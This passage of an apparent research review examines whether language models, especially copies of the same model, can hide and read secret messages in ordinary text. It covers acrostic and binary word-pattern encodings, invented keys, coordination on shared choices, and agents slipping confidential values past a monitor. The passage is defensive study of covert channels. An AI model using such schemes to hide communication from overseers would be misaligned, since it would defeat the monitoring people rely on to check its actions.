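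Newer schemes have started to do without a shared model, a shift Yan and colleagues trace to 2024. In Guo and colleagues' scheme, the receiver needs a secret key and the sender's list of tokens, but not the model or the prompt. They used it to send 8-bit payloads in about 50 tokens, with an error rate of at most 0.1%.

Fleshman also developed a scheme that tolerates differences between the sender's and receiver's probabilities and works between model families, though it needs more text. To recover 90% of the messages, a receiver needed 84 to 108 tokens when it used the sender's model, depending on the model, and 168 to 396 tokens when it used one from another family.

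The same-model advantage in this test depends almost entirely on when the sender stops. Fleshman's sender checked whether its own model could read the message, and stopped soon after it could. At that point, the Gemma and Llama models each recovered every message sent by a copy of itself. Llama recovered 19% of Gemma's messages and Gemma recovered 60.5% of Llama's, so the same-model advantage averaged about 60 percentage points. With enough text, every pair recovered every message and the advantage was zero.

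## Swapping the receiver when the encoding rule is supplied

When the experimenters supply a complete encoding rule in plain English, a different model should in theory read a message as well as a copy of the sender does. In October 2026, Tailor and colleagues tested this by giving the same texts to three receivers.

### The texts and the first readings

The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all among their developers' smaller and cheaper models. As senders, they had to answer an everyday request, such as a request for travel advice, and hide a phrase of one to four words in the answer using one of six encoding rules supplied by the experimenters. Three rules convert the phrase to a standard computer notation (Base64, hexadecimal or binary), one replaces each letter according to a fixed table, and two are acrostics, which set where the letters of the phrase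 must appear in the text. Each model wrote 400 texts under each rule, for a total of 7,200.

The receiver got the request, the answer, the rule and a note that the payload was a short phrase. Its reply counted as correct if the letters matched those of the payload, regardless of spaces and capitals. Each model first read its own texts, as in the earlier studies.

| Rule | Claude reads Claude | GPT reads GPT | Gemini reads Gemini |
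|---|---|---|---|
| First acrostic | 79% | 61% | 99% |
| Second acrostic | 72% | 9% | 95% |
| Base64 | 86% | 83% | 85% |
| Hexadecimal | 73% | 81% | 86% |
| Binary | 5% | 13% | 83% |
| Letter substitution | 38% | 72% | 88% |
| All rules | 59% | 53% | 89% |

Every score in the table comes from a same-model pair, yet scores under the binary rule range from 5% to 83%, so identical weights are not enough for a pair to succeed.

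### Sender failures and receiver failures

To tell a sender's failures from a receiver's, Tailor and colleagues wrote a program that is given the payload and searches each text for it. At first it searched only for the forms that each rule most obviously suggests. After studying the texts, the researchers added searches for six less obvious patterns. To check for accidental matches, they ran the new searches on 1,500 texts with the wrong payload and found none.

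GPT's 9% under the second acrostic was mostly due to its errors as sender. The rule requires a minimum number of sentences, and 337 of GPT's 400 texts were too short. Only 17 had every letter in its place. In a further set of runs, the researchers looked at 382 texts in which GPT had encoded this acrostic incorrectly. GPT as receiver returned exactly what the text spelled out, mistakes included, in 287 of them, and the intended phrase in only 19. It was reading correctly, and the texts contained little more for a different receiver to recover.

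The program also found the payload in 168 texts where the receiver had failed to return it. Claude missed 80 in its own texts, Gemini 62 and GPT 26. These texts make up about 4% of those in which the program found a payload and 7% of all failed transmissions.

These 168 cases matter in a safety test because the recovery rate counts them as failures, just like texts that contain nothing, even though the information got out and a better receiver could have read it. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026), a study of defenses against hidden messages, similarly notes that after a text is rewritten to destroy its payload, one receiver may fail to recover it while another might succeed. It adds that a receiver's partial output is evidence of a leak only if it beats a suitable chance baseline.

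The number 168 is probably too low because the program recognizes only certain forms. Still, the known misses don't change the overall scores much. If Claude had read all 80 of its own, its recovery rate would have risen from 59% to 62%.

### Texts that followed the rule

Tailor and colleagues then gave all three models 1,725 of the texts, of which Gemini had written 1,508, Claude 140 and GPT 77. The cleanest comparison uses texts whose payload had the form the rule suggested and did not also appear openly. Claude wrote 45 such texts and GPT wrote 27.

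| Sender | Claude as receiver | GPT as receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 41 of 45 (91.1%) | 43 of 45 (95.6%) |
| GPT | 26 of 27 (96.3%) | 27 of 27 (100%) |

By the earlier formula, the same-model advantage is

(91.1 + 100 − 95.6 − 96.3) / 2 = −0.4 points

So pairing different models caused almost no loss in decoding here. GPT was the slightly better receiver for both senders. Of the texts Claude wrote, Claude failed to decode four and GPT only two, so GPT decoded at least two that Claude did not.

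The samples are small. If GPT had misread one of its own texts, the estimate would have been −2.2 points. Treating the readings as independent gives a 95% margin of roughly ±6 points, so a same-model advantage of a few points could have gone undetected. All four scores were also above 90%, which left little room for a same-model receiver to do better than a different model.

Another comparison, which includes Gemini, supports the same conclusion. In some texts, the coded string was a visible run of characters. Claude recovered 86 of the 87 such texts in Base64, and the other two models recovered all 87. In hexadecimal, Claude recovered 53 of 56 and the others recovered 55 each. The theory predicts such similar results when a rule leaves no choice of code.

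### When the rule left the form open

The binary rule doesn't specify how the ones and zeros should appear in the text. A row of digits would be conspicuous in travel advice, and Gemini often encoded the digits as patterns in its word choice. The first version of the program therefore found no payload in any of Gemini's 400 binary texts, even though Gemini had recovered 331 of the payloads.

The six added searches found the payload in 706 more texts across the rules, 675 of them written by Gemini. This raised Gemini from last among the senders, with a verifiable payload in 42.8% of its texts, to first, with 71.0%, while Claude and GPT stayed just below 50%. Tailor and colleagues caution that a match shows only that the payload can be read in this way, not that Gemini chose the pattern deliberately or that the receiver used it.

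With these texts, swapping the receiver greatly changed how many payloads were recovered. The table gives the number that each receiver recovered, with each kind of pattern identified only by a letter. A text can contain more than one kind.

| Kind of pattern | Texts | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 158 | 1 | 19 | 157 |
| B | 162 | 1 | 1 | 158 |
| C | 146 | 0 | 20 | 138 |
| D | 38 | 0 | 5 | 37 |
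| E | 14 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| F | 8 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Gemini's score when paired with a copy of itself greatly overstates how well an agent running on Claude or GPT could read these messages. On the texts with pattern A, Gemini recovered 99% of the payloads, GPT 12% and Claude less than 1%.

### Shared habits or skill

This gap has two obvious explanations. Gemini may look for word patterns because it shares the sender's habit of using them, or it may be better at finding and decoding such patterns, whoever wrote them. Either would produce the results in the table above. To separate them, researchers would need to give all three receivers many texts of the same kind written by Claude and GPT. That reverse test is missing because those two models rarely write this way.

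Of the 158 texts with pattern A, Gemini wrote 153 and GPT wrote five. Gemini recovered all but one of the 158, so it recovered at least four of GPT's five. GPT recovered only four of the eight texts it wrote with any of these patterns, so it recovered at most four of its own five with pattern A. Depending on which texts each model recovered, the same-model advantage for Gemini and GPT could be from about −7 to +45 points. That range doesn't include the sampling error from having only five texts by GPT.

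How well each model read its own word patterns provides some evidence that skill matters. Gemini recovered 636 of its 675 texts of this kind (94%), GPT four of eight, and Claude seven of the 22 with a result. If having the same weights were enough, Claude should have done much better. However, the samples for Claude and GPT are tiny, and their texts may have differed from Gemini's in other ways.

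Tailor and colleagues also tried to find out where Claude and GPT went wrong. They took 72 of Gemini's texts, 12 for each kind of pattern, and gave the two receivers different amounts of help.

| Help given | Claude | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original rule | 5 of 72 | 16 of 72 |
| Instructions on which pattern to read, and where | 57 of 72 | 30 of 72 |
| Same instructions, but extracting and decoding in separate steps | 25 of 72 | 29 of 72 |
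| The correct symbols, ready to decode | 56 of 72 | 72 of 72 |

(The last two rows use a slightly stricter standard, which requires an exact match. By that standard, the second row would be 55 and 28.)

Claude failed mainly because it didn't know what to look for. Once it had the instructions, it recovered 52 more payloads and still recovered all the earlier ones. A copy of the sender could already have this knowledge through a shared habit, although a more capable receiver might also work it out from the text. The barrier between the two models is also easy to remove, because a sender that could tell Claude which pattern to read would get most of its messages through.

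GPT instead had trouble extracting the symbols from the text. It decoded every message when it had the correct symbols, but fewer than half when it had only the instructions. It even failed on eight texts that it had read without help. For pattern A, neither Claude nor GPT extracted exactly the right symbols from any of the 12 texts, even with the instructions.

One likely reason is that language models process tokens instead of individual letters. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested eight open models on letter-level tasks and found that they counted the characters in an English word much less accurately when the word took up more tokens. This sort of difficulty would hamper a receiver whichever model wrote the text, so it counts as a lack of skill.

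The models' settings may also have contributed. GPT ran at low reasoning effort, Claude had a thinking budget of 16,384 tokens, and Gemini used its developer's default. The researchers note that these settings aren't comparable. Some of Gemini's apparent skill could therefore come from extra reasoning, and GPT might read many more of the texts at a higher setting.

In the assisted tests, the researchers also told the receivers where in the text the payload began and ended, which they had worked out from the known payload. An unaided receiver would have to find this location itself. The researchers didn't give Gemini the assisted tests, so there is no measure of how well it extracts symbols when the pattern is known.

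*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) found that models are often poor at predicting their own behavior. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% probability that its solution to a programming problem would use at least one of a list of common functions, but it did so in only one of five runs. Training improved such predictions, but tests across models gave no clear evidence that the improvement came from privileged access to a model's own workings. Gemini's copy is therefore unlikely to succeed by accurately simulating how the sender would write, though it could still share the sender's habits without being able to predict them.

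Skill probably explains a good part of Gemini's lead. How much the shared habits add is unknown, and the large gap between Gemini and the other receivers shouldn't be reported as a same-model advantage.

### When a likely guess passes for decoding

Tailor and colleagues tested whether a receiver reads the payload or just returns a likely one by having an editing model alter 60 texts that Gemini had written and read correctly. Their program then checked what each edited text encoded.

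When the wording changed but the hidden phrase stayed the same, Gemini returned that phrase in 59 of 60 cases. When the edit replaced the whole phrase, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases, so it wasn't just making phrases up. But when the edit changed a single character of the phrase, Gemini returned the new version in only 4 of 58 cases, the old phrase in 44, and something else in 10.

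An edit changed the hidden phrase "media molds us" to "meeia molds us", but Gemini still answered "media molds us". It had never seen the original text in that conversation, so it must have corrected the spelling. When "ocean trash" became "pcean trash", Gemini rearranged the new letters into a word and answered "pecan trash". It gave the edited phrase when "virtual care here" became "virtual case here", where both versions are made of ordinary words. It also left "tolar is clean" unchanged, so it didn't correct every misspelling. It is unclear whether Gemini made the corrections while extracting the symbols or when writing its answer.

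A short calculation shows how much such corrections can raise a score. Suppose that the payload has 12 letters and the receiver reads each one correctly with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. It then reads the whole phrase correctly with a probability of 0.95¹², or 54%. Now suppose that it can also repair any single wrong letter because it knows English. The probability of at most one error is

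0.95¹² + 12 × 0.05 × 0.95¹¹ = 0.54 + 0.34 = 0.88

The recovery rate rises from 54% to 88%, although the receiver extracts the letters no better than before. If the payload were 12 random letters, the rate would stay at 54%.

Guessing by the receiver can also hide the sender's mistakes, so a high recovery rate can overstate how reliably the sender encodes the phrase. Among the 2,400 texts that used the two acrostics, the receiver recovered the phrase from 294 in which at least one letter was not in its prescribed place. Under the first acrostic, Claude as sender placed every letter correctly in 221 of its 400 texts, and Claude as receiver recovered the phrase from 108 of the other 179.

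Language models have long tended to give a likely answer instead of the correct one. In *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. In one case the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", and GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found the same tendency in o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, which decoded such ciphers correctly 92% of the time for the likeliest answers and 47% for the least likely.

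Some newer models do something similar when they copy text from an image. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, scrambled some of the words in a document and asked models to transcribe it. Of the errors that GPT-5.4 mini made on the scrambled words, 24% restored the normal spelling. Gemini 3 Flash never did this. Its successor often corrected spellings in the edit test, so this behavior seems to depend on the task or the version, and we can't assume it holds across a model family.

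It is unclear whether guessing favors same-model pairs. Any model that knows English could repair "media molds us", but nobody gave Gemini's edited texts to Claude or GPT. Claude and GPT each read edited versions of a few of their own texts, but the samples were too small to show much. Claude returned the new phrase after two of four full replacements, and GPT after one of three.

One control for guessing is to use random letters as payloads. *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (2025) tested random letters on a small model trained to decipher English messages from examples. Accuracy dropped significantly when the examples revealed only part of the key, but returned to 100% when they revealed all of it. For hidden messages, a receiver that decodes rather than guesses should do about as well with random letters as with phrases. If same-model and cross-model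 scores both fell by the same amount, guessing would have inflated them equally, and the same-model advantage would be unaffected.

Guessing doesn't account for every message that a receiver recovered and the program failed to decode. In the further runs, one rule hid four binary digits, which can't be guessed from English because they don't spell anything. For 241 of the texts by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, applying the rule literally gave the wrong digits, but Qwen as receiver returned the right ones for 205 of them. Random guessing among the 16 combinations would have been right about 15 times. The receiver was probably using something in the texts that the program's strict check missed.

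That possibility matters for the 946 successful recoveries in the main set where the program found no payload in any form. Gemini accounts for 498, Claude for 347 and GPT for 101. Some may be lucky or educated guesses. Others may rely on patterns that nobody has identified, and a private understanding between copies would be hardest to notice in those texts. Of the 1,725 texts that all three models read, the researchers' software had found no exact reconstruction for 517, but Tailor and colleagues don't report the three receivers' scores on those separately.

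## One-shot tests without an agreed code

Tailor and colleagues told both models which encoding rule to use, and Claude and GPT still struggled when the rule left something open. When no rule is given, the sender has to choose a code and the receiver has to infer it from a single message, with no feedback or second attempt, so shared habits should matter most in this setting.

### Supplied keys and invented keys

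SPY Lab, a research group at ETH Zurich, reported a one-shot test without an agreed code in *How LLMs Could Use Their Own Parameters to Hide Messages*, a blog post from October 2025. A sender encrypted a short message using a method of its choice, and several models then tried to decrypt it. None of them could run code, so they had to do the calculations in writing.

In the first test, the sender and receiver shared a secret key, a list of numbers, but the receiver didn't know how the sender had used it. OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini was a particularly good sender. Models from two other families, DeepSeek and Gemini, decrypted its messages as often as o3-mini itself did. So there was no sign of a same-model advantage, even though the sender was free to choose its method.

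One likely reason is that any model that knows some cryptography will think of the same few methods when it sees a list of numbers. Receivers also didn't have to pick the right method on the first try. In a later test from the same post, o3-mini often tried one method after another until a readable message appeared. Any capable receiver can do this. If wrong methods produce gibberish, trying several can remove the benefit of sharing the sender's habits, as the earlier calculation showed.

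The later test suggests another possible reason. In that test, o3-mini had to encrypt a message with the key and hide the result in a harmless text, but it often ignored the key. When it did, a receiver without the key was at no disadvantage. If the same thing happened in the first test, some of the messages were easy for every model to decode, and a monitor could have read them too.

o3-mini also often made simple calculation mistakes when encrypting, whereas receivers that had found the right method rarely failed to apply it. The sender's mistakes spoil a message for every receiver, so they shrink any same-model advantage. If a sender garbles half of its messages beyond repair, a true advantage of 20 points will show up as only 10.

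In the second test, the researchers supplied no key. The sender had to use the Latin name of a bird as the key, and the receiver had to come up with the same name. This time the choice of receiver mattered. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, read about half of the messages that it had encoded correctly, and other models did worse.

By the earlier agreement formula, a receiver that tries a single bird can't succeed more often than the sender picks its most common choice. The receiver succeeded half of the time, so GPT-4.1 must have picked the same bird at least half of the time, even though there are thousands of bird species.

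A different model that knew which Latin bird name GPT-4.1 gives most often would have read at least as many messages as GPT-4.1's copy did. A monitor could have done the same after asking GPT-4.1 for the Latin name of a bird a few dozen times. The copy had an advantage only over receivers that didn't know the name. SPY Lab lists the models' inability to invent a key that others can't guess as one of the main obstacles to hidden communication.

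In the third test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on phrases that mentioned one bird species. The fine-tuned model became more likely to use that species as its key, both when it encrypted and when it decrypted. No other model could read its messages, presumably because the others had little reason to pick that species.

This is good evidence that habits can cause a same-model advantage, because changing the habit changed which models could read the messages. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces habits this distinctive. Secrecy also depended on keeping the training data private, since anyone who had seen the phrases would have known which bird to try.

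SPY Lab suggests that models from different companies could become less alike as the later stages of their training become more elaborate, which would make such private keys more common. It acknowledges that others expect models to become more alike.

### Which habits models have in common

If habits explain these results, closely related models should agree more often than unrelated ones, even when there is no message to hide. This can be checked with tests by Aharon and colleagues, who gave more than 20 models the questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question offers a short list of options, such as five years or five prizes. In one version, respondents just pick an option. In another, they guess what a partner would pick, and in a third, they try to coordinate with a partner who sees the same options.

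The table gives the normalized coordination index for two of these versions. Random picking scores 1. The Llama column pools answers from three models, and the Qwen column pools answers from two.

| Questions | Instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam | Coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | Pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
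| Nottingham | Coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People barely agreed when they picked for themselves and did much better when they tried to coordinate. The models agreed almost as much when no partner was mentioned as when one was. This suggests that most of the models' agreement comes from fixed habits and only a little from predicting what the partner will do.

Trying to coordinate could lower the models' scores. When a question offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, people who wanted to match their partner overwhelmingly chose money. The models most often chose chocolate, and they scored 2.71 when they tried to coordinate and 2.80 when they simply picked.

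More reasoning didn't help either. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in a shuffled list. When the options were 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, most people chose 2000, whether they were simply picking or guessing a partner's choice, but models often chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list. If two copies of a model both pick out the prime, 1979 would work well as a code between them. A human monitor might never think of it, though another language model might identify it.

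The three Llama models agreed with one another more than a mixed group of models did. This is consistent with a same-model advantage, but the Llama models have different weights, and their pooled answers don't show how much more often each would have agreed with its own copy.

An instruction could also partly make up for the models' lack of shared habits. When Aharon and colleagues told the models to choose as a person from Nottingham or Amsterdam would, agreement in the mixed group rose to human levels or above. On a question that offered five times of the week, models given this instruction almost always chose Saturday night. They scored 4.74 out of a possible 5 when asked to coordinate, which means that two randomly drawn answers matched about 95% of the time. A sentence in both agents' contexts can thus produce much of the agreement that would otherwise come from identical weights.

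A code usually involves several choices. In *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) found that instances of Claude models often agree on a broad type of scheme but rarely on every detail. This affects how large a same-model advantage can be. Suppose that copies of a model match on any one detail 80% of the time and different models match 60% of the time, independently of the other details.

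| Details that must match | Copies match on all | Different models match on all | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 5 | 33% | 8% | 25 points |
| 15 | 4% | 0.05% | 3 points |

With fifteen details, copies of the same model still succeed about 75 times as often as different models, but both almost always fail. The two kinds of pair can therefore have quite different habits even when the absolute difference in their success rates on a hard test is small.

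### Agreeing on a cipher

*Scales of AI Covert Communication* (Ding, Engels and Yang, 2025), a student project for an MIT course, compared same-model pairs with mixed pairs in a simpler task, using Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The sender and receiver got the same key, a whole number from 1 to 32, and the sender had to encrypt a second number from the same range. The instructions didn't say how to combine the two numbers, but advised the models to choose the procedure that an arbitrary partner would be most likely to use. The encrypted number was in plain view, so the task tested agreement on a cipher rather than concealment.

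Each pair played 20 rounds and learned after each one whether the decryption had worked, so only the first round is a one-shot test. In that round, Gemini paired with itself succeeded 40% of the time, or 55% when Python did the arithmetic.

The 3% or so success rate of random guessing is too low a baseline, because two different ciphers sometimes give the same answer. The models' procedures included ordinary addition and XOR, which compares two numbers digit by digit in binary. These give the same result whenever the two numbers have no 1 in the same binary position, so a sender that adds and a receiver that assumes XOR would succeed for about 24% of the 1,024 possible combinations. Such accidental matches raise the success rate more for pairs of different models, which presumably choose different ciphers more often, so they make the same-model advantage look smaller than it is.

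Ding and colleagues compare the pairings after 20 rounds. Without Python, Gemini and Llama did worse with each other than either did with its own copy. This is hard to explain by differences in sending and receiving skill. If the sender's and receiver's skills add up, the two mixed pairs should have the same total score as the two same-model pairs. If the skills multiply, as when one model garbles half of what it sends, the product of the mixed pairs' scores should equal the product of the same-model pairs' scores. Either way, at least one mixed pair should do as well as the weaker same-model pair.

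The result is therefore better evidence of a same-model advantage than a high same-model score would be. But it is limited because it comes from two old models after 19 rounds of feedback, and the students report it only for the runs without Python.

The students also looked at which ciphers succeeded in the runs with Python. When Llama was the sender, the successful messages mostly used XOR, while Gemini succeeded with a variety of procedures. The students suspect that Llama did so much better because its choice of cipher was more consistent. The agreement formula is consistent with this explanation, because a model that nearly always makes the same choice agrees with its copy more often than one that varies.

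### A word game with a hidden signal

Shirnin and Kudelya (2026), in *For Your Eyes Only*, tested agreement and concealment together. The sender sees two words, learns which one is the target, and writes a description of each. The receiver sees the words and descriptions and has to name the target. Both know the rules, but they have no agreed way to mark the target. The payload is a choice between two words, the smallest possible.

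A receiver might favor the first description or one of the two words. To correct for this, the researchers play each pair of words twice, with each word as the target once, and count a success only if the receiver is right both times. Random guessing then scores 25%, and always choosing the first description scores zero. This rule also makes the scores lower than ordinary recovery rates. If the two rounds are independent, a receiver that is right 80% of the time scores 64%, and one that is right 60% of the time scores 36%.

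The researchers tested seven models on 300 pairs of words, and the receiver was always a copy of the sender. In one condition, the sender could write anything. In the other, it had to avoid signals that an ordinary reader would notice, and GPT-4o mini checked the descriptions. In the last column of the table, any description that GPT-4o mini flagged counts as a failure.

| Model | Free to signal openly | Told to hide the signal | Told to hide it, with inspector |
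|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 65% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96% | 54% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80% | 39% | 37% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 97% | 39% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 24% | 23% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69% | 9% | 5% |

Many senders wrote which word was the target, so the first column mainly shows that models can follow instructions. The inspector had the largest effect on gpt-oss-120b, which lost 15 points because it still marked the target openly after being told to hide the signal.

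Gemini 3.1 Pro scored an impressive 92% against a lenient inspector, which played a casual reader who knew nothing about the game and flagged only obvious markers. Subtler signals passed by design, so the score doesn't measure how many would have escaped a monitor looking for them.

The low scores also don't show that two copies had different habits. DeepSeek V4 Pro often reached the 2,500-token limit, which included its reasoning, while still reconsidering how to hide its signal. The researchers counted unfinished descriptions as failures. The model scored 23%, close to chance, but in many of the failed games its copy had no complete description to read.

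The kind of word pair made little difference for most models. A third of the pairs were near-synonyms such as "creator" and "maker", a third were abstract, and a third concrete. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 90% and 93% on all three kinds with the inspector, even though near-synonyms should leave less room for a distinctive signal.

The receiver's instructions probably mattered much more. It was told that one of the descriptions contained a signal. In a few informal attempts without this warning, Shirnin and Kudelya saw no successful coordination. Two deployed copies that haven't been told to look for a signal might therefore fail to coordinate, even if they succeed in the experiment.

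### Why the 100% is not a result

The researchers had three of the models read each other's descriptions to test whether the receiver had to be a copy of the sender. They used 30 of the 300 word pairs and kept the inspector. The sender had no indication that a different model would be reading.

| Sender | Read by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Read by gpt-oss-120b | Read by Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 70% | 53% |
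| gpt-oss-120b | 83% | 100% | 67% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 60% | 40% | 100% |

Shirnin and Kudelya chose the 30 word pairs because all three models had already succeeded on them with their own copies. As they note, this meant the same-model scores had to be 100%. The six cross-model scores in the table average 62%, but the 38-point gap is not a reliable measure of the same-model advantage.

Choosing word pairs in this way can make same-model receivers appear to have an advantage when they have none. Suppose every receiver succeeds on a random 62% of word pairs, whichever model wrote the descriptions. All three models would then succeed with their own copies on 0.62³, or 24%, of the word pairs, about 71 of the 300. If we pick 30 of those, the same-model scores will be 100% because of the selection, while the cross-model scores will stay at around 62%, which is the pattern in the table.

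On all 300 word pairs, the same three models scored 92%, 39% and 37% with their own copies, an average of 56%. That is lower than the cross-model average of 62%, but this comparison isn't fair either. On the 30 chosen pairs, each sender had already finished its descriptions in time and produced a signal that at least one receiver could read, which should have helped the other receivers too.

Another experiment in the paper nearly repeats the same-model measurement. The researchers used the same 30 word pairs but told the sender to steer its copy toward the wrong word. Since each word is the target once, this is the same task with the labels reversed. With the inspector, Gemini again scored 100%, but Qwen scored 40% and gpt-oss 23%. Both scores are far below the 100% in the table and not far from the models' scores on the full set.

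This suggests that many of the successes behind the 100% score were not repeatable, though the changed instruction may also have lowered the scores. When Gemini was free to signal openly, it scored 77% in this experiment, compared with 100% in the ordinary game.

Some of the original successes were probably lucky guesses. In the simplest case, a receiver either sees the signal or guesses at random, and a quarter of its guesses succeed. To score 39%, gpt-oss would have had to see the signal in 18% of the word pairs, and guesses would account for about half of its successes and slightly more of Qwen's. The real shares are probably lower, because games with unfinished descriptions can't be won by guessing. But a lucky guess could put a word pair on the list of 30 only if the receiver was a copy, not a different model.

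The selection had less effect on the results for Gemini as sender, because Gemini had succeeded with a copy of itself on 92% of all the pairs. On the chosen pairs, gpt-oss read 70% of Gemini's signals and Qwen read 53%, so changing the receiver probably reduced success by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. Each receiver's score comes from only 30 pairs and has a margin of error of more than 15 points.

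Even this drop could be due to skill. Gemini was also the better outside receiver for both other senders. It read 83% of gpt-oss's signals, whereas Qwen read 67%, and it read 60% of Qwen's, whereas gpt-oss read 40%. Gemini's copy may do well because Gemini is good at spotting signals, which is the same problem as with Gemini's word patterns in Tailor and colleagues' study.

The cross-model scores show that signals can pass between different companies' models without an agreed code. Most are well above the 25% expected from guessing. The lowest, 40%, is 12 successes out of 30, which random guessing would reach or beat about 5% of the time.

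### What an unselected test would need

The simplest improvement would be to have each of the three models read every sender's descriptions for all 300 word pairs. With nine sender–receiver pairings and two rounds per word pair, this makes 5,400 readings. The researchers already have the 1,800 same-model readings, so they would need only 3,600 more, and no new descriptions if they saved the old ones.

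Researchers could still exclude some texts, as long as they decided which ones before any receiver read them. For example, they could drop unfinished descriptions and those the inspector flagged. These exclusions depend only on the sender and the inspector, so they would affect all receivers of a given text equally. Researchers should then report the share of unfinished texts as a separate score, since it measures a failure by the sender.

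Testing the three same-model pairs on new word pairs would help separate skill from luck. Running them again on the 30 chosen word pairs would not be enough. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so a copy that guessed correctly by luck the first time would probably make the same guess again, and the score could come out near 100% a second time.

A temperature of zero tends to exaggerate differences between models' habits, as the earlier example showed. Adding several runs at the higher temperature that deployed agents use would give a more realistic estimate.

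Reporting how often the receiver was right in a single round would also help, because counting only double successes can turn a difference in skill into a small apparent same-model advantage. If model A reads its own signals correctly 95% of the time, B reads its own 65% of the time, and each reads the other's 80% of the time, the same-model advantage is zero. With double scoring, these figures become 90%, 42% and 64%, and the formula gives an advantage of about 2 points.

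The larger sample would make the biggest difference. For two models, the estimated same-model advantage has a 95% margin of error of at most about ±18 points with 30 word pairs and ±6 points with 300, if the four scores are independent.

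## Repeated games in which pairs build their own code

Unlike the receiver in a one-shot test, agents that work together for longer often find out whether a guess was right, and they can use the results to learn what each other's messages mean. In September 2026, Dineen and colleagues tested whether this feedback is enough for two agents to build a code from nothing. They could erase an agent's history without changing its weights, so their experiments also help separate the effect of identical weights from the effect of a shared history.

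### One bit of feedback per round

In the first game, the sender gets a confidential value from 0 to 3, a public inspection report and four summaries of the report that mean the same thing. It sends one summary to the receiver, which also sees the report and picks a number from 0 to 3. The team scores a point if the number matches the value, and both agents learn whether it scored. The receiver never sees the value, even after a wrong guess, and the sender never sees the guess. Neither agent gets a code, and their instructions are to maximize the score, with no explanation of how to earn it.

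The researchers used six models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. They ran 15 games of 24 rounds for each of nine pairings, then tested each pair on 16 more messages without feedback. Six of the nine pairings scored above the 25% expected from guessing, and Sol paired with itself reached 95%. Opus has no usable score as a receiver for Sol or for its own copy because its calls failed on every final check. Six models can form 36 ordered sender–receiver pairings, so most remain untested.

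A very simple program could also score 95%, so that score need not mean that two copies understand each other unusually well. Suppose the sender always uses the same summary for the same value. The program treats each summary separately, tries a new value after each failure and sticks with one that works. If it has already received a summary n times, its next guess is right with a probability of (n + 1)/4, up to a maximum of 1. Over 24 rounds it receives each summary six times on average, and its expected accuracy is then 98.75%. A program that also uses the fact that no two summaries stand for the same value reaches 97% after eight rounds. Neither program uses any knowledge of English or of how Sol tends to choose its words.

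Two copies of Sol learned more slowly than that, probably in part because the sender was still changing its choices. In a set of 20 games, their accuracy was 54% after eight rounds. The researchers then continued each game in two versions, one in which the agents were still told whether they had succeeded and one in which they were not. With this feedback, accuracy rose to 87.5% by round 24. Without it, the agents kept exchanging messages but accuracy reached only 58%, a change within the margin of error.

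### Swapping the roles

With Sonnet as sender and Sol as receiver, accuracy was 64.7% over 30 games. When the two swapped roles, it was exactly 25%, because Sonnet gave the same answer on every final check.

Shared habits can't easily explain this difference. In the simple model of agreement, two models match equally often whichever one is the sender. A receiver that always gives the same answer also scores 25% with any sender, however clear the messages are. Sol did much the same when it had nothing to learn from, answering 0 on 319 of 320 final checks after the researchers erased its history. Sonnet had 24 rounds of results in its context but apparently didn't use them. This suggests that the models differ in skill at receiving, although Sonnet may also have been less inclined to look for a hidden value that nobody had mentioned.

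Such a difference can look like a same-model advantage. Suppose that Sonnet is just as bad at reading its own copy's messages and scores 25% there too. The earlier formula then gives

(95 + 25 − 64.7 − 25) / 2 ≈ 15 points

even though habits need not have played any part, because the two models' skills don't simply add up.

The scores also vary a lot between batches. Sonnet and Sol, in that order, scored 64.7%, 53.3% and 49.2% in three batches of 30 games with the same prompts and settings, so a ten-point difference between two pairings could easily be noise.

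Reading the messages didn't seem to require much insight into the sender. Dineen and colleagues used Sol's record of its own successes to build a table that matched each summary to the answer that had most often been right. In the same games, the table recovered 61.3% of the final values and Sol recovered 64.7%. In principle, any model that makes good use of its record could do about as well, whether or not it is a copy of the sender.

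### Updates in the sender's own words

In the second game, the sender writes its own messages. It works for a security company and knows which of a customer's four connections is malicious, but must keep this confidential. In every round, it summarizes the same public report in one sentence. A monitor reads the summary first and can reject it, in which case the round counts as a failure. Otherwise, the receiver, which is the customer's agent, chooses a connection to block. Both agents learn whether the choice was right, and the sender also sees which connection the receiver chose.

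Five models each played the sender in ten 60-round games, and Sol was always both the receiver and the monitor. The table shows the results of each sender's 160 final checks, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Sender | Messages delivered | Findings recovered | Share of all 160 | Share of those delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 160 | 158 | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Terra | 160 | 154 | 96.2% | 96.2% |
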